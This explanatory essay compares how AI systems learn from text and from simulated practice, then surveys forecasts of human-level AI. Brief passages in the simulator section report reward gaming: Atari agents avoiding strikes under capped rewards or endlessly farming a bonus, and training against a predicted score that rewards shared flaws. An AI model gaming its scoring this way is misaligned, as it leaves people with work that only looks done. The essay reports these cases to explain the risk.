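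Text is an unusually rich kind of experience. A chemist may spend a year discovering that a reaction needs a certain catalyst and then report it in one sentence. A model that trains on that sentence gets the result without the year of failed attempts. Trillions of words therefore contain the results of far more experience than any one person could have, which helps explain how a system that has never examined a patient can answer medical questions. But people rarely write down how hard to grip a wet plate or how a pump sounds just before it fails, so even a huge collection of text contains little about such things.

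The supply of text is also limited to what people have written or recorded. Transcripts of speech to children are already scarce. When Warstadt and colleagues put together the first BabyLM collection, they could find fewer than 10 million words of such transcripts, and they filled most of the rest with subtitles, books and Wikipedia.

Large models have far more text to learn from, but they would use it up quickly if each proportional cut in error required multiplying the amount of text. On Frank's curve, halving the error above the floor takes 8.7 times as much text, and halving it again takes 76 times the original amount. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, halving the error twice would require more than 1,100 trillion. The curve comes from small models and conversations with children, so the exact figures won't carry over to a large model, but the general problem will as long as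 the same pattern holds.

When training text is limited, developers can reuse it, although Wilcox and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first 20 passes. Developers can also have a model write new text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained small models on up to 200 million words of invented family conversations written by GPT-4, and scores rose on all four of their tests, including world knowledge. But GPT-4 had learned from human writing, so much of what the small models gained was probably human knowledge passed on through GPT-4.

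Reading also cannot give a learner an answer that nobody has recorded. If no chemist has tried a reaction at 80 degrees, a model can make an educated guess from similar reactions, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A toddler who wonders whether a spoon floats can drop it in the bath. Similarly, a program learning a board game can try a move, see what follows and play as many new games as its computers allow.

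## Learning in simulation: games, robots and computer tasks

A simulation is a computer-run environment where a system can practise faster and more cheaply than in the real world. Board games are the simplest case because the rules specify exactly what each move does and who has won. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned entirely by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

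### How a program teaches itself Go

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a forecast of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learns:

1. The network starts with random settings, so the first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times from the current position, mostly following moves that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried. It tends to play the move it explored most.
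3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner.
4. The training software adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search and its forecasts come closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next games, where it also makes the search stronger.

Step 4 reduces an error with two main parts:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

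Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of z, π is the probability that the search gives each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. If the network forecast 0.2 in a position where the player went on to lose, the first part is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and it shrinks as the forecast moves towards −1. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network does alone, which gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate.

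AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Someone who played three games a day for 50 years would finish about 55,000 games, so even the shorter run included about 90 times as many.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught program learned "ladders", a capturing sequence that people learn as beginners, only late in its training.

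### Practice by the century

AlphaGo Zero could afford so many games because they were short and ran side by side. The time that practice takes is

elapsed time = practice needed / (speed-up × number of copies)

where the speed-up is how much faster than real time each copy runs. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take more than 12 years one after another, so about 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment for the run to finish in three days.

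OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2, needed far more practice than a person. *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (Berner et al.) reports that the system trained for ten months and beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI says it played against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. (OpenAI also gives an average of 250 years a day, but 45,000 years over ten months is about 150 a day.) For a person, eight hours of play a day for ten years adds up to 3.3 years. OpenAI Five had roughly 13,500 times as much practice, and it could use only 17 of the game's characters.

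The same reasoning applies to money. Suppose a person learns a task in 100 attempts that cost $10 each, while an AI needs a million attempts. If a simulated attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, training the AI costs $100, a tenth of the $1,000 spent on the person's practice. If every attempt uses a real machine and costs $1, training costs $1 million. Poor sample efficiency therefore adds little expense in a cheap simulator but can make training outside one too expensive. OpenAI warned that such massive amounts of experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

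### One tester and 49 games

Video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, became the standard test of this kind of learning after DeepMind introduced its deep Q-network (DQN) in 2015. DQN saw only the screen, the score and the list of possible actions. It learned to estimate the value of each action, meaning how many points would eventually follow from it. After every action, training moved the estimate towards a target:

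target = points just earned + γ × best estimated value on the next screen

The number γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less. With γ at 0.99, ten points count as 9.9 when they are one step away and 3.7 when they are a hundred steps away. This makes it hard to learn games in which points come long after the actions that earned them.

DQN played 200 million frames of each game, which is about 924 hours or 38 days at normal speed. The human baseline came from one professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice on each game. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) points out that DQN had almost 500 times as much experience. DQN also stored its frames and learned from each about eight more times.

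To combine games with very different points systems, researchers use the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN scored above 75% in more than half of the 49 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. Lake and colleagues credit it with human-level performance on 29 games, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, states that it outperformed testers on 47% of the games, which would be 23. Lake and colleagues probably counted 75% of the tester's score as human level.

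### The same agent against a world record

The choice of human makes a much larger difference. In the game Alien, random play earns 227.8 points and the human tester earned 7,127.7. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses these values. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lists a world record of 251,916 and a score of 83,683 for MEME, a DeepMind agent from 2022. MEME's score is about 12 times the tester's and a third of the world record.

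| Player | Points in Alien | Score if the tester is 100% | Score if the record is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 228 | 0% | 0% |
| Tester | 7,128 | 100% | 2.7% |
| MEME | 83,683 | 1,210% | 33% |
| World record | 251,916 | 3,648% | 100% |

MEME's play is twelve times as good as a human's on one scale, and the same play is a third as good on the other.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) replaced the tester's scores with the records for 58 games. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200% against the tester but 4.2% against the records, and it beat the record in only two games. Fan and colleagues later reported an average of 10,077% against the tester for their own agent, but a few enormous scores can produce such an average, and the agent broke only 24 records in 57 games.

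World records are a harsh standard because the holder is the best of everyone who submitted a score and may have played for hours, while researchers usually stopped the agents after 30 minutes. But the time limit explains little of the gap between agents and record holders. When Toromanoff and colleagues reran Rainbow under stricter rules, removing the limit raised its median score relative to the records only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

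The tester is a low standard by comparison. Two of Lake's co-authors tried Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practised for at most 20 minutes. They scored 7,810 and 6,710, while the tester averaged 4,335. Their scores come from single sessions and the tester's from 30, so luck may have raised theirs, but DQN was still below 10% of the tester's level after 924 hours. A sample of people who regularly play these games would be a more useful baseline than either the tester or the record-holder.

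### Agents with two hours to practise

"Superhuman" on Atari could also mean learning a game as quickly as the tester did. The survey of AI researchers has separate questions about when AI will outperform testers on all Atari games and when it will beat novices on half of them after 20 minutes of play.

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that their agent, MEME, passed the human baseline on all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of play. Its predecessor, Agent57, needed 78 billion frames, or 41 years.

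Researchers measure learning speed with a test called Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. At normal speed, 100,000 actions take 111 minutes, close to the tester's two hours. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to match the tester overall under this limit. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues introduced BBF, which also matched the tester but with much less computation. After two hours of play, BBF was roughly as good as DQN was after 256 hours.

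An overall score can conceal large differences between games. BBF passed the tester on the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, but in 2023 no agent could match the tester on all 26 games with two hours of play. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares five agents under the same limit, and the best, DreamerV3, has a mean of 125%. It reached only 13% in Alien but 683% in Boxing, where it scored 82 points against the tester's 12.1. Boxing alone accounts for about 26 of the 125 percentage points in the mean.

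These agents need less experience because they do more computation on it. BBF makes eight learning updates for every action, whereas DQN made one update for every four actions. Other agents build a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action, and use its predictions to plan or to practise. Two hours of real play can then yield many hours of simulated play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that one such agent, EMERALD, needs 17 hours of computing on a graphics card to learn from less than two hours of Breakout, while a rival method needs 75 hours.

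### What people already know about a new game

By 2023, the best agents needed about as many hours of play as the tester to reach a similar average level. The agents started with no prior knowledge, whereas the tester had decades of experience and already knew, for example, that ladders lead upwards. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this kind of knowledge helps.

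Researchers built a simple game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. Then they redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or the shortest solution. A different group of 120 online workers played each version without being told the goal.

| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
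| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above for the background, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No useful visual cues at all | 20 | 40 |

Specific knowledge, such as what a key is for, helped people less than the general idea that things that stand out are worth investigating. In the version without any of the visual cues, people took eleven times as long and wandered almost at random. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many people gave up on that version even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

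A reinforcement learning agent couldn't solve this game, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it, and 6,500 when the pictures were uninformative. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because engineers had designed its network to treat similar patches of the screen in the same way, which is also a prior.

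Visual knowledge may explain only part of the human advantage. If losing all the cues also made people eleven times slower in the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 actions, which is about 120 times fewer than the agent needed. But they would still know that things fall, that arrow keys move the character and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they could hardly finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The experiment shows that prior knowledge accounts for a large share of people's speed, but it can't measure how well people would learn without any.

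Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much.

### What a simulator has to supply

Practice in a simulator helps with a real task only if the simulator behaves like that task. A program must also be able to score each attempt, and starting a new one must take little time and few resources. Even Atari games can fail to meet these requirements. Toromanoff and colleagues found that a software bug could freeze the game Battle Zone, so that 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game.

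Faulty scoring is harder to notice, because the agent seems to be learning. The training software for many agents capped each reward at 1 to keep the numbers manageable. In Bowling, this made a perfect series of strikes worth no more than a single pin, and agents learned to avoid strikes. In Bank Heist, an agent learned that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and it spent the rest of the game collecting that bonus repeatedly.

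| Work | Does the simulator behave like the real thing? | Can a program score the result? | How soon can a new attempt start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Exactly | Yes | At once |
| Formal proofs | Exactly | Yes, for validity | At once |
| Writing software | Nearly | As far as the tests go | Seconds to hours |
| Handling objects with a robot | Roughly | Often | At once in simulation, slowly on hardware |
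| School reform | Poorly | Only in part | After years |

Mathematics suits simulated practice almost as well as Go does, because a proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, however strange the method. The checker doesn't assess whether the theorem was worth proving. Software is nearly as well suited, but a program can pass every test and still be badly written, or do something harmful that nobody thought to test for.

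Scientific problems vary in how well they can be simulated. Schwarzer and colleagues mention control of the plasma in a fusion reactor as one of reinforcement learning's successes. Physicists have equations for how plasma moves, but nobody has equations for how a city will respond to a new rent law. A language model could play the landlords and tenants, but an AI that practised in this simulation would learn what works on the language model, not necessarily what works on people. In a drug trial, doctors can measure the result well enough, but they have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, and they can't start again with the same patients in their original condition.

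### Practice grounds for language models

Developers now build such environments for language models. One might be a copy of a software project with a bug and a set of tests. Another might be an imitation online shop where the model must order a blue shirt for under $30 and a program checks the order. *EnvHarness* (2026) cites recent environments for software engineering, phones and web browsing. Building each one by hand is slow, and a model that practises in only one shop may learn the quirks of that shop. Several projects cited in *EnvLunch* (2026) therefore generate environments automatically, along with programs that check the model's work.

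Training often compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of all the attempts

Suppose four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so training makes the last attempt more likely (its advantage is +0.3) and the first less likely (−0.3). If all four score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Running the attempts can be the slow part of training, especially when the task is research and each attempt means training another AI. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a faster method, in which a language model reads each proposed solution and predicts its score, and training uses the prediction instead of the real score. The simulator is then the same kind of model as the one being trained.

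If every prediction is 0.1 too high, the average also rises by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same and training is unaffected. But if predictions are too high only for solutions with a particular flaw, training makes that flaw more common. Because the two models start out the same, they may well overlook the same flaws. Running some of the solutions to check them would catch some of these errors, but would use up some of the time saved.

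### From the simulator to a real robot

Training robots in simulation has long worked in at least some cases. OpenAI used the training system behind OpenAI Five to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. All the training took place in simulation, and the learned skill worked on a physical hand.

A skill learned in simulation doesn't always carry over to a real robot hand, because a simulator gets friction, weight and motor delay slightly wrong. An agent that practises for simulated years has plenty of time to find a grip that works only because of such an error. A common remedy is to vary these properties between attempts, so that the agent has to learn movements that work across all the variations. The real hand's properties are then more likely to fall within the range the agent has practised on.

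Agents can fail badly when conditions change, even if the change makes the task easier. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents that averaged 31 to 33 points in the normal game, slightly more than the human tester. When all the cars were stopped, which would make crossing easy for a person, the agents' average scores fell to between 0 and 7. They had apparently learned to time their steps to the moving traffic but had not learned that the aim was to reach the other side. A robot that has practised in only one simulated kitchen could fail just as badly in a tidier one.

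Engineers could avoid the mismatch by training on the real machine, but they would lose the simulator's speed and most of its parallel copies. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which sets up an inexpensive physical test for reinforcement learning, found the usual amount of training impractical on real equipment. Learning a single game from DQN's 200 million frames would take one machine 38 days without breaks or repairs. An agent that learns in two hours is much more useful here, so sample efficiency, which hardly matters in simulation, becomes important again.

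### Endless practice and limited reading

Simulation can produce more experience on demand, but only of what it simulates. A Go program, for example, can play another million games overnight without learning about anything else. Text covers a much wider range of subjects, but the supply is limited.

*AtariBench* (2026) shows the value of narrow practice. It compared models trained on text and images, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reinforcement learning agents that had each trained on a single Atari game. The specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games over 30 seconds of play. The general models have far broader knowledge of the world, and the training data for many of them presumably included text about these games, but text is a poor way to learn timing. None of the specialised agents could explain the rules or play a game it hadn't practised.

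Current language models combine the two sources, usually in the same order as AlphaGo, which first learned to predict expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. The models are first pretrained on text, which gives them the kind of knowledge that the players in Dubey's study used, such as what keys and doors are for, and then trained with reinforcement learning in environments.

Pretraining has to come before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Suppose a pretrained model solves a programming task once in 20 attempts on average. In 64 attempts it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once, and training can then make whatever worked more likely. A network with random settings would produce gibberish and might not write a working program in a trillion attempts. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because every game of Go has a winner,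 however badly both sides play. Most work doesn't guarantee a success to reward, so a model has to reach a basic level by other means before practice can help.

Practice then teaches a model things that text does not. A model that has only read about debugging has mostly seen finished programs, whereas in an environment it makes its own mistakes and finds out which repairs work. It may also discover methods that nobody has written down, as AlphaGo Zero did when it came to prefer corner sequences that were new to professional players. It is less certain how far these gains extend beyond the tasks in the environments. On ARC-AGI-3, recent models learned unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people, which suggests that the gains can extend to other small, well-defined problems.

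Combining learning from text with practice in simulation works least well for jobs that have neither a good written record nor a good simulator. A technician who looks after the only machine of its kind in a factory learns from a few breakdowns a year and from colleagues who never wrote down what they knew. An AI in that job would have general knowledge of engineering from its reading and perhaps some practice on simulated machines of other kinds. It would have to learn the rest from the same few breakdowns as the technician, and running thousands of copies of the AI wouldn't provide more breakdowns to learn from.

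## How forecasts define and model the human level

A forecast's definition of the human level determines whether it has to account for that technician. "Every task" includes looking after the only machine of its kind, while "most economically valuable work" can exclude it. Such differences in wording can change the forecast date by decades, even among people who agree about what AI can do today.

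### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that used two definitions: HLMI, which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

The 69-year gap is hard to defend. If a surgeon's job is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do the job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Neither question was about when employers would adopt the machines, so slow adoption can't explain the gap.

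The survey led up to the two questions differently. Before giving a date for full automation, researchers had to estimate when particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, and think of a job that would be among the last. That probably drew their attention to the hardest cases. A researcher answering the HLMI question could say 2047 without thinking of any such job. People also tend to give later dates when asked how likely HLMI is by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it becomes 50% likely.

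These forecasts are now out of date. The previous year's survey had given 2060 and 2164, so in one year the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier. The researchers answered before AI reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics or solved important open problems.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is far away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between two well-known forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, is how much they think can be inferred from those scores about replacing people at work. They disagree less about what next year's scores will be. Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of about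 2031 for AGI at the time, while Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it will take several more decades.

### An exam, a conversation and an Atari game

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, gave Metaculus forecasters a list of four tests instead of a phrase like "every task". One system has to pass all four and be integrated enough to explain its answers or describe what it sees in a game.

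| Test | Required result | Limit on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a judge | Reliably pass as human, at the standard of a former chatbot prize | None |
| Sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | 90% correct, on questions where people score at least 90% | None |
| The mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 75th percentile of students | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
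| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms | Less than 100 hours of play |

The SAT requirement specifies a reference population (students who take the exam) and a reference point (the 75th percentile). The last column is more unusual because it makes learning part of the definition. Web pretraining data almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could disqualify every leading chatbot regardless of its score.

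In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to collect keys and avoid traps in an underground maze, and points are so rare that DQN scored nothing. Anthony's criteria limit play to 100 hours, which is about 50 times as long as the human tester practised and about a ninth of what DQN had. MEME needed about 1,800 hours per game, 18 times the limit, to pass the human baseline on every Atari game, although the criteria set a different target, exploring 24 rooms. The limit covers only play, so a language model may have read a description of every room before its first attempt without that counting as practice.

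By mid-2026 the Metaculus question was still open, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance of one after 1 November 2029. In October 2025 the median had been 17 October 2027, so it moved by only six weeks during months of rapid progress.

A second Metaculus question is about "general" AI and requires it to pass harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine. The median forecast moved much further over the same period, from June 2033 to 8 November 2030. Forecasters evidently became more optimistic about AI, but not about how soon it would meet the supposedly easier definition in the first question.

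Another forecast suggests that the limit on learning the game does not explain the date for weakly general AI. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes instead of 100 hours, yet in 2025 its 61 forecasters gave a median of 28 February 2026, well before that date. They may have expected a specialised program to do it, whereas Anthony requires the same system to hold a conversation. AtariBench found that general models still have trouble with timing in Atari games. Developers may also have little reason to run an old chatbot contest or to keep SAT exams out of their training data, in which case the forecast for weakly general AI partly depends on when somebody arranges the tests.

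The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the forecast for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed with the question unresolved, although by then AI could do far more than most people had expected when the question opened. This history is worth remembering when reading the current forecast date.

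### Milestones that refer to the best people

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is mainly interested in when AI could take over AI research. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) therefore uses milestones that refer to the staff of a leading AI company or to the top experts in each field.

| Milestone | Comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace the company's entire coding staff |
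| Superhuman AI researcher | Makes all human AI researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

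Two of these milestones measure AI against the range of human ability, so their difficulty depends on how much people differ. The model does the same for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It places an AI on the human distribution of taste, moves it along that distribution as training improves, and converts its position into a rate of research progress.

A simplified version shows how the spread among human researchers affects the superintelligence milestone. Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and learns four times as much from each experiment. If every standard deviation multiplies learning by the same factor, that factor is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. A superintelligent researcher is six standard deviations above the best human, or nine above the median, so it learns 4³ = 64 times as much per experiment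 as the median researcher. If the best human learns only twice as much as the median, the superintelligent researcher learns 2³ = 8 times as much.

The scale matters here as much as it did for IQ and chess. Measured by subtraction, the gap between 1 and 4 is 3, and twice that gap above 4 is 10, so the definition requires an AI researcher 10 times as good as the median. Measured as a ratio, the gap is a factor of 4, and multiplying 4 by that factor twice raises the requirement to 64 times the median.

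A wider human range can also make a forecast earlier or later. If AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations a year, a wider range makes each one a larger improvement, so research speeds up sooner. If AI gains a fixed amount of absolute skill a year, a wider range takes longer to cross. Forecasters therefore need evidence of AI's rate of progress in the same units as the human range. Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier provides some of this evidence, but it covers small research problems that can be scored quickly, not the choice of a company's next big project.

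Cotra prefers a milestone that doesn't depend on ranking people. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) defines "parity" as the point at which the leading AI company would be better off firing all of its human technical staff than giving up its AI agents. A company could reach parity by running a huge number of agents, even if none of them had the taste of its best researcher. At parity, the agents have to keep the research going without technical staff, at least well enough to beat what people could do without agents. This is a harder test than being worth more to a company than a few employees. Electricity meets that lower standard at most companies, but it can't run a laboratory without people.

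### Training computation from the brain

The forecasts described so far rest mostly on judgement or recent trends. An older approach is to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs and predict when developers will be able to afford it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the speed of the human brain to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

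Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) asked instead how much computation it would take to *train* such a system. Its target was transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The central formula is

training computation = computation per subjective second × subjective seconds per sample × number of samples

A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. A sample is a piece of experience long enough to show whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

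Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes six hypotheses in the report. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor sizes the model by the information in human DNA. Three neural-network anchors start from the brain's processing power and the amount of data that AI models of different sizes need, and they differ in the length of the feedback loop. The lifetime anchor, which covers a person's brain from birth to age 32, is the easiest to calculate:

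10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Thirty-two years is almost exactly a billion seconds. The brain's computing speed is much less certain, with common estimates ranging from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Developers have already trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the estimate for one human lifetime. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 36 human lifetimes. Llama 3 was not transformative, so matching the brain's computation isn't enough if the training method is less efficient. Cotra expected this, and the report's median requirement for the lifetime anchor with 2020 methods was about 10²⁸ operations, or 10,000 times the estimate for one lifetime. The anchor's prediction therefore depends mostly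 on a guess about how much less efficiently machines learn than children.

### Why long feedback loops are expensive

A language model gets feedback on its prediction as soon as it sees the next word. A manager who reorganises a department may wait a year to find out whether it helped. If AI has to learn management only from such results, each sample contains a year of experience. Suppose a model uses 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and needs 10¹⁴ samples. (These are round numbers, chosen to show the effect.)

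| Length of one sample | Training computation | Extra wait if affordable computation triples each year | Extra wait if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³⁰ | None | None |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10³³ | 7 years | 4 years |
| 1 week | 6 × 10³⁵ | 12 years | 6 years |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10³⁷ | 16 years | 8 years |

The affordable computation in the last two columns includes gains from better algorithms as well as from better chips and larger budgets. Forecasters call this total effective compute.

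Cotra's term for the length of a sample, "effective horizon length", has confused readers, partly because the report defines it as an amount of data but measures it in seconds. It also differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Cotra's figure describes how long it takes a model to get useful feedback during training.

The two are related, however, and METR's results undermine the rows of the table that assume the most training. If models had to practise every long task from scratch, nobody could yet have trained one to complete tasks that take a skilled person hours. Pretraining, which gives feedback on every word, evidently taught these models much of what they needed, and reinforcement learning on a modest number of longer tasks taught them more. Some skills, such as reorganising a department, may still require feedback that takes a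 long time to arrive.

### How the report could be right and twenty years late

The report's median date was about 2050. In a retrospective read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would produce the AI boom, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and says later dates come mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

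In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses an analysis by the researcher Crox, who had data from 2020 to 2025 that Cotra lacked. Crox found that Cotra's report had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow each year. This error has a large effect on the forecast because it compounds annually.

Algorithmic progress is the clearest example. A study available in 2020 found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was halving every 16 months. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed a halving every three and a half years and a total improvement of at most about a hundredfold. Over ten years, the study's rate would cut the requirement by a factor of about 180, and Cotra's by a factor of about seven.

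Readers of the retrospective argued about whether one bad parameter had caused the forecast's error. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested that the cause was social pressure, and that if algorithmic progress had been set correctly, another assumption would have been changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had relied on the only study of algorithmic progress then available, and that even rounding its figure up would have left the forecast far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update shortened the timeline through about five other changes, so the original model must have been flexible enough to give an earlier date. That is a fair point about the model, but it isn't evidence that anyone used this flexibility to please colleagues.

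Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a deeper objection in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, agreed with many specific criticisms but still defended the method. He argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it is useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI will arrive. If the computation needed would be affordable within the century even on a generous estimate, forecasters can't dismiss transformative AI as a distant prospect.

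This defence is still convincing, since the report gave a serious reason to expect transformative AI within decades when many people did not expect it. However, the report's best guess now looks poor. The anchors are so far apart that the result depends on how they are weighted, and there is no biological basis for choosing the weights.

### From slow learning to a distant date

In Cotra's model, developers can compensate for poor learning efficiency by using more computation. Some sceptics instead think AI learns so inefficiently that human-level AI must be far off, and a few put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

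AlphaStar is often cited as an example of AI needing far more practice than people. It first learned by copying human games, then played about 60,000 years' worth of games against itself to reach the top league in StarCraft II. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, about 2,600 times less. Concluding from this gap that human-level AI is far off requires four premises: the gap is real, the experience that AI lacks is scarce, computation can't replace that experience, and AI's learning efficiency won't improve much in the period being forecast.

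The gap exists when measured in some units. Children get more out of additional words as they grow, while Frank's small models hardly did. But Cotra thinks the fairest comparison within a game is how much computation a person and an AI use to reach the same level, and by that measure the gap can reverse. In June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, close to what *Hurtling through 2026* estimates for a typical ten-year-old. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the child's brain would perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. Cotra estimates that a leading model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so Fable would have had to process 450 million tokens, or 2,500 a second, to use as much computation.

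This comparison leaves out pretraining, which presumably included guides to one of the most popular games ever made. Cotra also set a harder test to limit that advantage. An AI must win at Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game, as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. It gets similar practice time and must not have read guides to the game. By August 2026 no AI had come close. Agents with software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. They probably had less practice than the human in Cotra's test, but Cotra doubts that more practice would have closed the gap.

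Prior knowledge doesn't explain every case of fast learning. On ARC-AGI-3, where the rules are new to everyone, ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Current models therefore learn quickly in some new settings and slowly in others, and the first premise is true only for some kinds of learning.

Some jobs offer much less experience to learn from than others. Experience is easy to get where a good simulator exists. Psychotherapy and old company software are better examples for the sceptics. Privacy keeps almost all therapy sessions out of any training set, and a reader at Astral Codex Ten reports that coding assistants are excellent at writing a Game Boy emulator, which has thousands of public examples, but hopeless with decades-old code that nobody outside the company has seen. Some experience also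 goes out of date. StarCraft players reportedly learned AlphaStar's habits after repeated games, and a system with fixed skills would do worse in a hundred games over a month than in five games in one afternoon.

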